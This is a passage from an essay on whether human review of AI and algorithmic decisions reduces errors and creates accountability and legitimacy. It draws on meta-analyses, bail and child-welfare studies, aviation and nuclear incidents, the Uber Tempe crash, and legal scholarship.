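*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

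In one set of experiments from their review, an AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they raised its error rate from 27% to 31%. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which cut its error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is a problem for organisations that use human review as a safeguard on AI systems that outperform their staff.

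Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that these experiments mostly predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, partly addresses this concern. It used AI agents to find and read the studies and included only experiments with generative AI. It drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

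The positive figure is relevant to a town that has officials and is thinking of buying an AI system. It doesn't show whether a town that already has the system should keep the officials as reviewers, which is the subject of premise 3. The negative figure is more relevant to that question, but it rests on only 171 comparisons, since few experiments measured the AI alone. In some of these, the person alone did better than the AI alone, so the loss came from following the AI. Picking the better performer after seeing the results also favours whichever side was lucky, which probably exaggerates the gap a little.

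The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.35 is a poor guide to any particular office. Their automated method may also have made mistakes, and they checked it on only 30 papers at each stage.

### Few mistakes that only a person would catch

Xu and colleagues looked for cases in which a person could help. They put 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts and the ability to notice deception. On the questions kept for the final comparison, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

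The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Since the AI was wrong on about 31%, people working alone would have correctly answered fewer than a third of the questions it got wrong. If they had replaced all of its answers with their own, then for every 100 questions they would have corrected about 9 answers and replaced about 28 correct answers with wrong ones.

Somebody who always knew which side to believe could have reached about 78%. Xu and colleagues had a program choose between the answers based on each side's confidence. It scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

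On the questions where the AI was least sure, they also tested showing people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from adopting right answers. People improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

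None of the participants was chosen for expertise, and some of the questions were graduate-level science. A benefits official judging claims would surely do better than a member of the public answering questions about chemistry. People did have something to add on questions about spotting hidden motives, where they scored 83.3% against the AI's 81.7%. They caught attempts at manipulation, while the AI caught technical threats.

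A fair objection to experiments like these is that they remove what makes a reviewer useful. Participants can't call the applicant, nothing bad happens if they are careless, and the researchers choose the cases. Field studies avoid these problems but make it harder to know the right answer.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of the people it would have detained.

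The selective labels problem makes these overrides hard to assess, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned judges by shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released more of them, so the records showed how a larger share behaved after release. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated this trend across judges to estimate how defendants would have behaved if all of them had been released. They then compared each judge with a hypothetical policy that followed the algorithm and released the same share of defendants, so the comparison did not penalise judges for being strict or lenient.

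On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, which is about 24 more missed court dates or new arrests for every 1,000 people released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. About six judges, or 10%, beat the algorithm, so premise 3 was false for them but true for most of the court.

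The good judges were no more experienced than their colleagues, and they used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. They seem to have differed in how they used the other information in the file. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's facts alone. The good judges did better than the program that imitated them, so the extra information must have helped. The other judges did worse than the program that imitated them, which suggests that the extra information mostly made their decisions worse.

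For most of the judges, knowing things the machine did not made their decisions worse, which matters because defenders of human review often cite such knowledge in its favor. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, while the weaker ones put far more on demographic factors such as race.

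A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these findings. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 arrests. For a random half of them, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that courts use in dozens of US jurisdictions. The judge's decisions were about equally accurate with and without it. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than the judge's own decisions, chiefly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

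The studies tested different things, which explains at least part of the disagreement. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested who was better at ranking defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued, including the cut-off. In Dane County, among cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the system recommended cash bail for about 36% of people and the judge imposed it on about 25%. A score can rank people well and still produce bad recommendations if the county sets the cut-off too low. The county could fix that by raising the cut-off, without asking a judge to correct the result thousands of times.

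Whether the judge or the machine does better in Dane County also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without it. For new violent crimes, the data favour the judge even if unnecessary cash bail is only about a third as bad as wrongly releasing someone without it.

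In Utah, by contrast, judges were harsher than the recommendations based on the same risk score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a trial with 9,855 cases, reports that judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 53% of all cases when they did not see the recommendation and in 46% when they did. The score uses the same nine facts about a defendant everywhere, but each place has its own rules for turning it into a recommendation.

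The Utah figures also show that "error" is hard to define when a machine predicts the future. Among people the judges released without seeing the score, 9.8% of those for whom it recommended release were arrested again within two years, compared with 17.4% of those for whom it recommended stricter conditions. The score therefore identified a riskier group. Yet 83% of that group were not arrested again, so an auditor who counted individual outcomes would mark most of the judges' lenient overrides as correct.

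Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what a person will do if the court doesn't intervene, but a judge needs to know whether intervening would change anything. Some people will be arrested again with or without cash bail. Others would stay out of trouble if released, but not if bail made them lose, say, their job. A judge who overrides the score for people like these may be making better decisions, but the improvement wouldn't show up in a test of the score's predictions.

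In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### What the person knows and the machine doesn't

Experiments with radiologists show the effect of extra information more clearly, because the experimenter can provide or withhold it. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's history and sometimes with an AI system's predictions. When an X-ray shows a cloudy patch, a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely and the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely, but the AI was trained only on images and could not use this information. The researchers compared every answer with the combined view of five chest specialists.

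The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions moved their answers towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' answers about 4% closer to the specialists', but the specialists had read the history too, which may have favoured radiologists who did the same.

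Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well the best possible combination of the radiologists' and the AI's readings would perform. They scored how well each method separated sick from healthy patients, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect separation earns 1. The AI scored 0.85 and the ideal combination 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but on average they failed to combine it with the AI's predictions.

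Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did manage it. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families the county should investigate. From August 2016, a program gave most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on government records. For the highest scores, it recommended an investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to refuse. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some database searches return zeros, as though events in a family's past had never happened. As a result, the program had shown screeners some scores that were too low and others that were too high.

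De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the screeners investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. These shares would have been the same if the screeners had simply followed the displayed score, so they had noticed danger that the program had missed.

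Later events support the screeners' judgment. The county offered services to more than half the investigated families in the group with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. Offering services is also a human decision and doesn't prove that a child was at risk, but it came after a visit to the family. The screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families whom the program had wrongly placed in the top category, compared with 66% of all the families it had placed there.

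This is the best field evidence in favour of review, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why it worked. The screeners heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which were correct even when the program's copy was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The reviewers at Minab, by contrast, depended on the same faulty record as the software.

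The study is also limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and "right" means what the program would have shown without the fault, which may differ from the child's true risk. It shows that screeners protected families from a faulty program, but doesn't establish that they would have improved on one that worked properly. That protection is still useful because an organisation can't know in advance when its software will fail, but screeners hired since then may lack the experience that made it possible.

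### Rare disasters

The average error rate is a poor way to judge a safeguard against something that almost never happens. When the town's officials review a machine that is wrong 2% of the time, they add 21,400 mistakes over a million decisions. Now suppose one decision in a million would be a disaster as harmful as 100,000 ordinary mistakes, and the officials would stop it 40% of the time. Review would then prevent harm equal to 40,000 ordinary mistakes on average, more than the 21,400 it adds, so it would be worth having. A trial of 1,000 decisions would almost certainly include no disaster, so review would appear only to do harm.

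Critics can reply that the 40% is a guess, because nobody can measure a catch rate for events that rare. Reviewers who have approved thousands of harmless cases may well miss the terrible one, and they can also cause disasters themselves. Two famous cases illustrate the two sides.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later said he had reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar then detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glare of rocket engines.

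Petrov used his knowledge of what a sensible American attack would look like, which was not part of the software because it was designed to detect bright flashes. It is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war, since Petrov could not order a launch himself and his superiors might also have waited for the radar.

Petrov's case also fits the formula, because he reviewed only the satellite system's alarms. The system was right nearly all the time if quiet minutes are counted, but every alarm of a nuclear missile attack that any country has ever had was false. Among the outputs that reached him, e was therefore close to 100%, far above any break-even point. An officer who automatically rejected every alarm would also have been right every time so far, so Petrov's decision is weak evidence that people are good at spotting false alarms. It is much stronger evidence for having a person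 review an alarm that is usually false before anyone takes an irreversible action.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the planes would meet and told the Russian crew to descend.

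Seconds later, the two planes' collision-avoidance devices, which communicate with each other, told the passenger jet's crew to climb and the cargo plane's crew to descend. One of the Russian pilots pointed out that the device was telling them to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew kept following him. The cargo crew followed their device, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

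The automatic warning was correct, so the Russian crew's choice was a false override. The controller was not reviewing the device, and he couldn't see its instructions to the pilots. The crew had seconds to choose between the controller and the device, and the rules they had learned did not say clearly which to follow. German investigators blamed the controller's late warning and the crew's decision to keep descending. They also criticised the unclear rules and the practice of leaving one controller alone at night.

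The devices worked as a pair, so each one's instruction was safe only if the other crew obeyed theirs. This made the override far more dangerous than one wrong answer among many benefit claims. Both crews would probably have survived if they had ignored the devices and followed the controller, who had spoken only to the Russian plane. They collided because one crew followed its device and the other followed the controller.

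International rules now tell pilots to follow their collision-warning device even when a controller says the opposite. A similar rule in Petrov's bunker could have been catastrophic. Rule-makers can see the difference in advance. A collision warning is usually correct, leaves seconds to act and depends on both crews following it, whereas a missile alarm had never been right and could be checked by radar within minutes.

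## Whether a reviewer makes a decision accountable

Premise 4 is that accountability requires control over the decision and that the reviewer lacks this control. It needs a separate test, because a reviewer's effect on the error rate doesn't show whether the reviewer can explain individual decisions.

### What accountability requires

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation that did something, and the forum is whoever may question and pass judgment on that conduct, such as a court, a manager, a parliament or an ombudsman. The actor has to explain and justify the conduct and may face consequences, either formal ones such as a fine or informal ones such as a damaged reputation. The consequences only have to be possible, so an official whom a tribunal questions and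 then clears has still been held accountable.

Being accountable for a decision is different from causing it. A programmer whose faulty income rule led the town to refuse the woman's claim may never hear of her, while a minister may have to answer in parliament for letters they never saw. Accountability is also different from legal liability. A court can order the town to pay damages without anyone explaining the refusal, and an ombudsman can question and criticise officials but cannot punish them.

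A record doesn't make anyone answer for a decision either. The town's log may show that a particular official approved the refusal at 2:32 one afternoon. Bovens argues that this kind of openness is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine the conduct.

### From signing to answering

The argument that human review creates accountability is roughly that someone must answer for a decision that can cost a family its rent, and a machine cannot. On this argument, the reviewer answers for the decision by signing it.

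Most people agree that someone must answer for a decision, but it need not be the person who signed it. According to Bovens, a forum can hold accountable the whole organisation, its head, any of its members, or each individual for their own part. Courts often choose the organisation, because outsiders can rarely work out who did what when many people have handled a decision. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The town could therefore answer for a refusal that no official had signed, although its residents would pay any fine through their taxes, and the fine might not trouble anyone who worked there.

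The claim that a machine cannot answer for its decisions is also sound. A language model can give reasons and reply to questions, but its stated reasons may not be what led to the output, and a tribunal cannot fine, demote or shame it. If the tribunal ordered the town to stop using the program, the town would face the consequence.

The weak step is assuming that an official who signs a decision can answer for it. The tribunal knows from the signature whom to summon, but that person may have nothing to say. Suppose the tribunal asks why the woman's income counted as over the limit. An official who read her payslips can point to the figures, and the tribunal can check them. An official who had 20 seconds can say only that the program proposed a refusal and the summary looked normal, which honestly explains why the official signed but not why she was refused.

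A reviewer's signature is still useful if the tribunal goes on to question the manager who allowed 20 seconds to review each claim. In most public organisations, each official answers to a superior, so the tribunal can trace responsibility upwards. But it may stop once it has found a signature, in which case the signature has protected the manager.

### What a reviewer needs in order to answer

To explain a decision, a reviewer needs to know the case and to have had time to learn about it. For the forum to judge the reviewer fairly, the reviewer must also have had the power to refuse without being penalised.

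Reviewers who know the case can catch a program's errors without understanding the software. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County spotted wrong scores without knowing about the technical fault, because they had other information about the families. A benefits official who sees only the program's summary lacks that kind of information, however much training they have had on how the program works.

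A reviewer may have the power to refuse but find it hard to use. Many offices require written reasons when a reviewer departs from the machine's proposal but not when the reviewer accepts it. Green lists such requirements among the measures that deserve testing, since they might discourage careless overrides. But they also make agreeing the easier choice when the reviewer is busy. The town could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official agreed.

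These conditions come in degrees. An official with two minutes and a sympathetic manager has some control over the outcome and can answer for some of it. Bovens thinks the morally most adequate approach is to judge individuals by their actual contribution. His example is medical tribunals, which try to establish how far a doctor's own performance met professional standards.

### The moral crumple zone

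Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the phrase for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, and the gauge they used instead misled them. The plant's managers had also put off dealing with a pipe that had been clogging for weeks. A presidential commission discussed these wider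 causes but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, is a harder case. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. As Elish acknowledges, the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. But the plane's design made recovery harder. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The manufacturer already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. News reports that focused on the pilots' fatal mistake left out much of the explanation.

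Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Because of a software error, it reported no dose after delivering one, so technicians repeated the treatment. Blame fell mainly on the machine and its manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months studying the cause. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has studied it. She chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so we can't use them to estimate how often operators take undeserved blame.

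### Who answered for the death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was what Baum and Laux call a switch, because the car would carry on unless she acted.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, and relied on the operator instead. Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before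 it.

The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Streaming records showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone (Newsday, 2023). When police drove the same car slowly along the road on a later night, the officer at the wheel could make out a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, a distance a car travelling at 45 miles an hour covers in just under ten seconds. The officer was expecting to see someone, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

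Uber also had several chances to prevent the death. The Volvo it had adapted came with emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for this, including that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had also stopped sending a second operator in each car. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the footage, and it had given Vasquez an award for her performance a few months before the crash.

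Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without asking them for a safety plan. Investigators learned that no state body had collected information to monitor the cars' safety, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

| Who | What could have prevented the death | What followed for them |
|---|---|---|
| Rafaela Vasquez | Watching the road and braking | A charge of negligent homicide; in 2023 a guilty plea to endangerment and three years' supervised probation |
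| Uber | Keeping emergency braking on, keeping a second operator, checking the footage | No criminal charge; a settlement with the family; the end of its tests in Arizona |
| Arizona | Requiring a safety plan before tests on public roads | Criticism and recommendations from the NTSB |

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors: Uber's poor safety practices, the state's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while drugs had impaired her judgment.

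The prosecutors took a narrower view. The office that would normally have handled the case had worked with Uber before and passed it to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter. At Vasquez's sentencing, her lawyer argued that with just one person in the car, an accident had been only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

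Tempe therefore fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez could have prevented the death, so blaming her was not a mistake. But she was the only one prosecuted, even though Uber had removed two other safeguards that might also have saved Herzberg. Elish notes that within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Uber still settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune, and the state's governor barred it from further tests.

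### Naming one person as an incentive

The best argument for making one person sign is that it changes what they do beforehand. Bovens notes that people who expect a forum to judge them often adjust their conduct in advance. An official who knows that a tribunal may ask about a refusal has a reason to open the payslips. Without a named person, everyone can assume that somebody else is checking. In an article on war crimes, the legal scholar Marta Bo quotes Hathaway and Khan on this problem in military targeting, where each participant in a strike that kills civilians can blame another part of the process.

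The incentive works only if the named person can act on it. Suppose the town expects an official to sign 200 claims a day, 5% of the proposals are wrong, and one wrong signature in 500 eventually leads to a reprimand. An official who signs without reading lets through ten errors a day and can expect a reprimand about once every ten weeks. An official who spends six minutes on each claim gets through only 80 a day and misses the target every day. Unless the reprimand is severe, the official will sign without reading.

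The incentive also pushes reviewers to avoid the mistakes that others are likely to notice, which may not be the worst ones. People appeal refusals but seldom payments, so an official who fears the tribunal has a reason to approve doubtful claims, while one who fears the town's auditors has a reason to refuse them. Fear of the more noticeable mistake may also explain why the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study grew stricter after a violent arrest.

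Vasquez had about as strong an incentive to pay attention as a reviewer can have, since somebody's life depended on it, and she still looked away. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began to monitor operators' attention as they drove. A warning the moment someone looks down probably does more to keep a reviewer attentive than the threat of a trial five years later.

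### When nobody seems to be responsible

Some philosophers think that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame, a problem Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control what it will do. Matthias argued that if a machine keeps changing its behaviour as it learns, nobody may have enough control over it to deserve the blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007 about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. If such a weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, he argued, it would be unfair to blame its programmer or the officer who sent it for a choice they did not make, and punishing the weapon would be meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

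Human review puts a person back at the point of decision, but if that person lacks the time or knowledge to decide, it makes the accountability gap harder to see without closing it. Elish writes that operators can end up absorbing responsibility where such gaps arise.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that the gap in criminal responsibility counts against autonomous weapons. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so a soldier who fires on a vehicle sincerely believing it is an enemy tank commits no crime, even if it is full of civilians. The same is true of someone who launches a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Wars fought entirely by people therefore already leave many deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. Heller argues that the gap with autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than this one,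 and he expects it to be smaller because the weapons should misidentify fewer targets.

Suppose soldiers misidentify 100 targets out of 1,000 and a court could convict someone in 5 of those cases, while autonomous weapons misidentify 40 and a court could convict nobody. Switching to autonomous weapons would raise the share of mistakes for which nobody could be convicted from 95% to 100%, but reduce the number of such mistakes from 95 to 40. Heller's argument depends on the number, and anyone at risk of being bombed by mistake has reason to agree with him.

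Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the comparison has no baseline because statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets are lacking. She also argues that human and machine errors can't be separated. Programmers decide what counts as a target, people label the data, and the software influences the officers who use it, so a single mistake may involve all of them. She doesn't accept that the accountability gap is inevitable, and thinks the law should adapt so that courts can deal with mistakes that arise from a whole system.

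The lack of a baseline weakens Heller's argument more than the mixing of errors does. Even if nobody can say which errors in an army with AI are the machine's, an observer could in principle compare the number of wrongful deaths with AI and without it, but armies don't publish the figures this would require. Crootof (2026) reports in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. But this is a share of the harmful incidents, so it doesn't show how many targets troops identified correctly. Heller answered Bo and his other critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

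### Paying victims without finding a culprit

Heller and Bo both write about criminal responsibility, which is a narrow part of accountability. Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, starts from the people who are harmed. She thinks it is right that criminal law punishes only wilful acts in war, and that states are responsible only for breaches of international law. But together these rules leave civilians with no remedy when an attack kills their relatives by accident.

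Crootof has long argued that states should compensate civilians they harm in war, whether or not the attack was unlawful. She calls these harms "war torts", after the branch of law that deals with compensation for injuries. A family would not have to prove that a particular officer was reckless or that the software was defective, so it could be compensated even when human and machine error are hard to separate. The cost would also give governments a reason to prevent accidents. Crootof thinks careless leaders would find this incentive harder to undermine than internal policies, such as the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, which Defence Secretary Hegseth largely dismantled before the Minab strike.

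Payment meets only part of Bovens's definition. A government could pay every family promptly and never explain why its missiles hit their homes. A rich state might also come to treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war. But human review offers these families less, since an officer's approval of the target gives them neither money nor an explanation. Crootof says that having a human in the loop "is not a solution". She cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its combat system had labelled the plane a fighter jet, and the crew fired although other data they had contradicted the label.

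### Do reviewers shield the people above them?

Green argues more broadly that rules requiring human oversight shift the blame for harmful algorithms from the people who chose and built them to the people who operate them. He thinks this would happen even if oversight worked well as quality control. Agencies and vendors can praise a tool for being more accurate than people, then blame the person who was supposed to check it when it fails. For example, an algorithm helps Austria's public employment service decide what support job seekers get. The service promoted it as objective and precise, but when critics objected, described it as only a second opinion that needs human review.

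His main example is from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the police chief told a television interviewer that he blamed the investigation rather than the software. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department used it almost entirely on Black suspects, although researchers had found that such software was less accurate on Black faces.

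Green concludes that the chief and the vendors should answer for the arrest because they put the tool in place. But a detective who gets a match from a system that is right once in 25 times should treat it as a weak lead at most, and this one apparently didn't. The detective's fault doesn't reduce the chief's. Bovens's framework lets a forum judge an organisation, its head and its staff for the same event, and the NTSB did almost that after the crash in Tempe.

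Green could reply that what a forum may do matters little if forums usually hold only the operator accountable. The criminal case in Tempe and the disciplinary measures in Detroit support him. But his evidence consists of examples, and other cases suggest that blame can fall on the wrong people even without a reviewer. Robodebt had hardly any reviewers to blame, yet its most senior figures faced almost no consequences. The Post Office blamed Horizon's errors on sub-postmasters, who used the system but had no role in checking it. Senior people can evidently protect themselves without a reviewer, though having one probably makes it easier.

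Whether reviewers and institutions are both held accountable depends largely on what the organisation has to disclose. If the town had to publish how many claims each official signs per day, a tribunal could see that the official in front of it had 20 seconds per claim, and could summon the manager as well. The refusal letter could name both the official who signed it and the manager responsible for the program and its staffing. Green would go further and require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it.

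### A test for a particular reviewer

Two questions help show whether a reviewer makes a decision accountable. The first is whether the reviewer could have rejected it without breaking a rule, missing a target or damaging their career. The second is whether they would have known why to reject it. Only the information they had at the time counts, because the reason usually looks obvious after an accident.

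The child-welfare screeners pass. They could refuse to follow most scores and could tell from the calls and records when they should, so premise 4 is false for them. The endocrinologist who disagrees with the AI tool about a nodule also passes, though refusing means more paperwork and worry for her. The officers who described checking Lavender's targets could refuse, but they seldom found a reason to in 20 seconds. The reviewers of the Minab strike could also have refused, but it is unclear whether they had enough reason to doubt their records.

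Premise 4 is right that accountability needs control when an individual has to answer for a decision. Its second half, that the reviewer lacks control, is true of some jobs and false of others, and an organisation can give reviewers more control by giving them more time or better records. Vasquez could have braked, and would have known why she needed to if she had been watching, so she could fairly answer for not braking, but not for the missing second operator or the disabled brakes.

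The same test applies to the people who design the review. Uber's managers could have kept two operators in each car. They could also have watched footage from their own cameras to see what operators did when alone, but they rarely did.

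## Whether human review makes a decision legitimate

An official may be able to explain a decision fully and still have no right to make it. Officials at the agency behind Australia's Robodebt scheme could have explained how it averaged incomes, but the scheme was unlawful. The people who received its demands therefore had no good reason to accept them, which means the scheme lacked normative legitimacy. Many paid anyway. Perceived legitimacy does not guarantee normative legitimacy, because people can be mistaken about whether a decision is legitimate.

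Accuracy is also distinct from legitimacy. The town could work out the woman's income exactly by reading her private messages, and she would still have grounds to reject the decision. She would have more reason to respect the authority of a tribunal that heard her patiently, followed its rules and made an honest mistake, even though she would lose money. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes administrative legitimacy as the state's durable claim to govern through rules and reasons, and treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient for it.

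A human reviewer might therefore give the woman a better reason to accept a refusal without making the decision more accurate. Or the reviewer might only make her more willing to accept it, without giving her a better reason.

### Being heard

The simplest argument for a human decision is that the applicant may know something missing from the file. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one person looked into it.

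Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, objects that a right to be heard would also attract people who were correctly refused. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim, and a reviewer cannot easily tell an honest story from an invented one.

Whether hearings reduce mistakes depends on how well the reviewer tells wrong refusals from right ones. Suppose the town refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the people wrongly refused appeal, and so do 150 of the others. If the reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals she hears and 10% of the right ones, she corrects 48 mistakes and makes 15, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 67. If she reverses 40% of the right ones instead of 10%, she makes 60 new mistakes and the total rises to 112.

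Some defenders of hearings think people should be able to take part in a decision about them even if nothing they say will change it. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, whom Huq quotes, links participation to people's responsibility as equal citizens and argues that the law's moral claim to their allegiance depends on it. Huq replies that governments often act without hearing the people affected. A legislature can cut a benefit without listening to each recipient, and few people think this is wrong.

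The comparison with legislation is limited, because everyone who loses money under a new law can organise and vote against the government, but no election will be decided by one woman's payslips. Huq notes that American law makes a similar distinction, and is much more likely to require a hearing when an agency decides about a few people based on facts about them. He also concedes that he cannot fully answer Allan, because he has no complete theory of what makes a state legitimate.

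### Reasons, and someone to reply to

A hearing does the woman little good if nobody explains the result. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, quoted in *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), writes that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". On this view, an official who gives the woman reasons treats her as someone who can judge them. The official must also be able to understand her reply. If she reads in the letter that her income was over the limit in March, and answers that her employer paid three months' wages at once, the official has to see why this matters.

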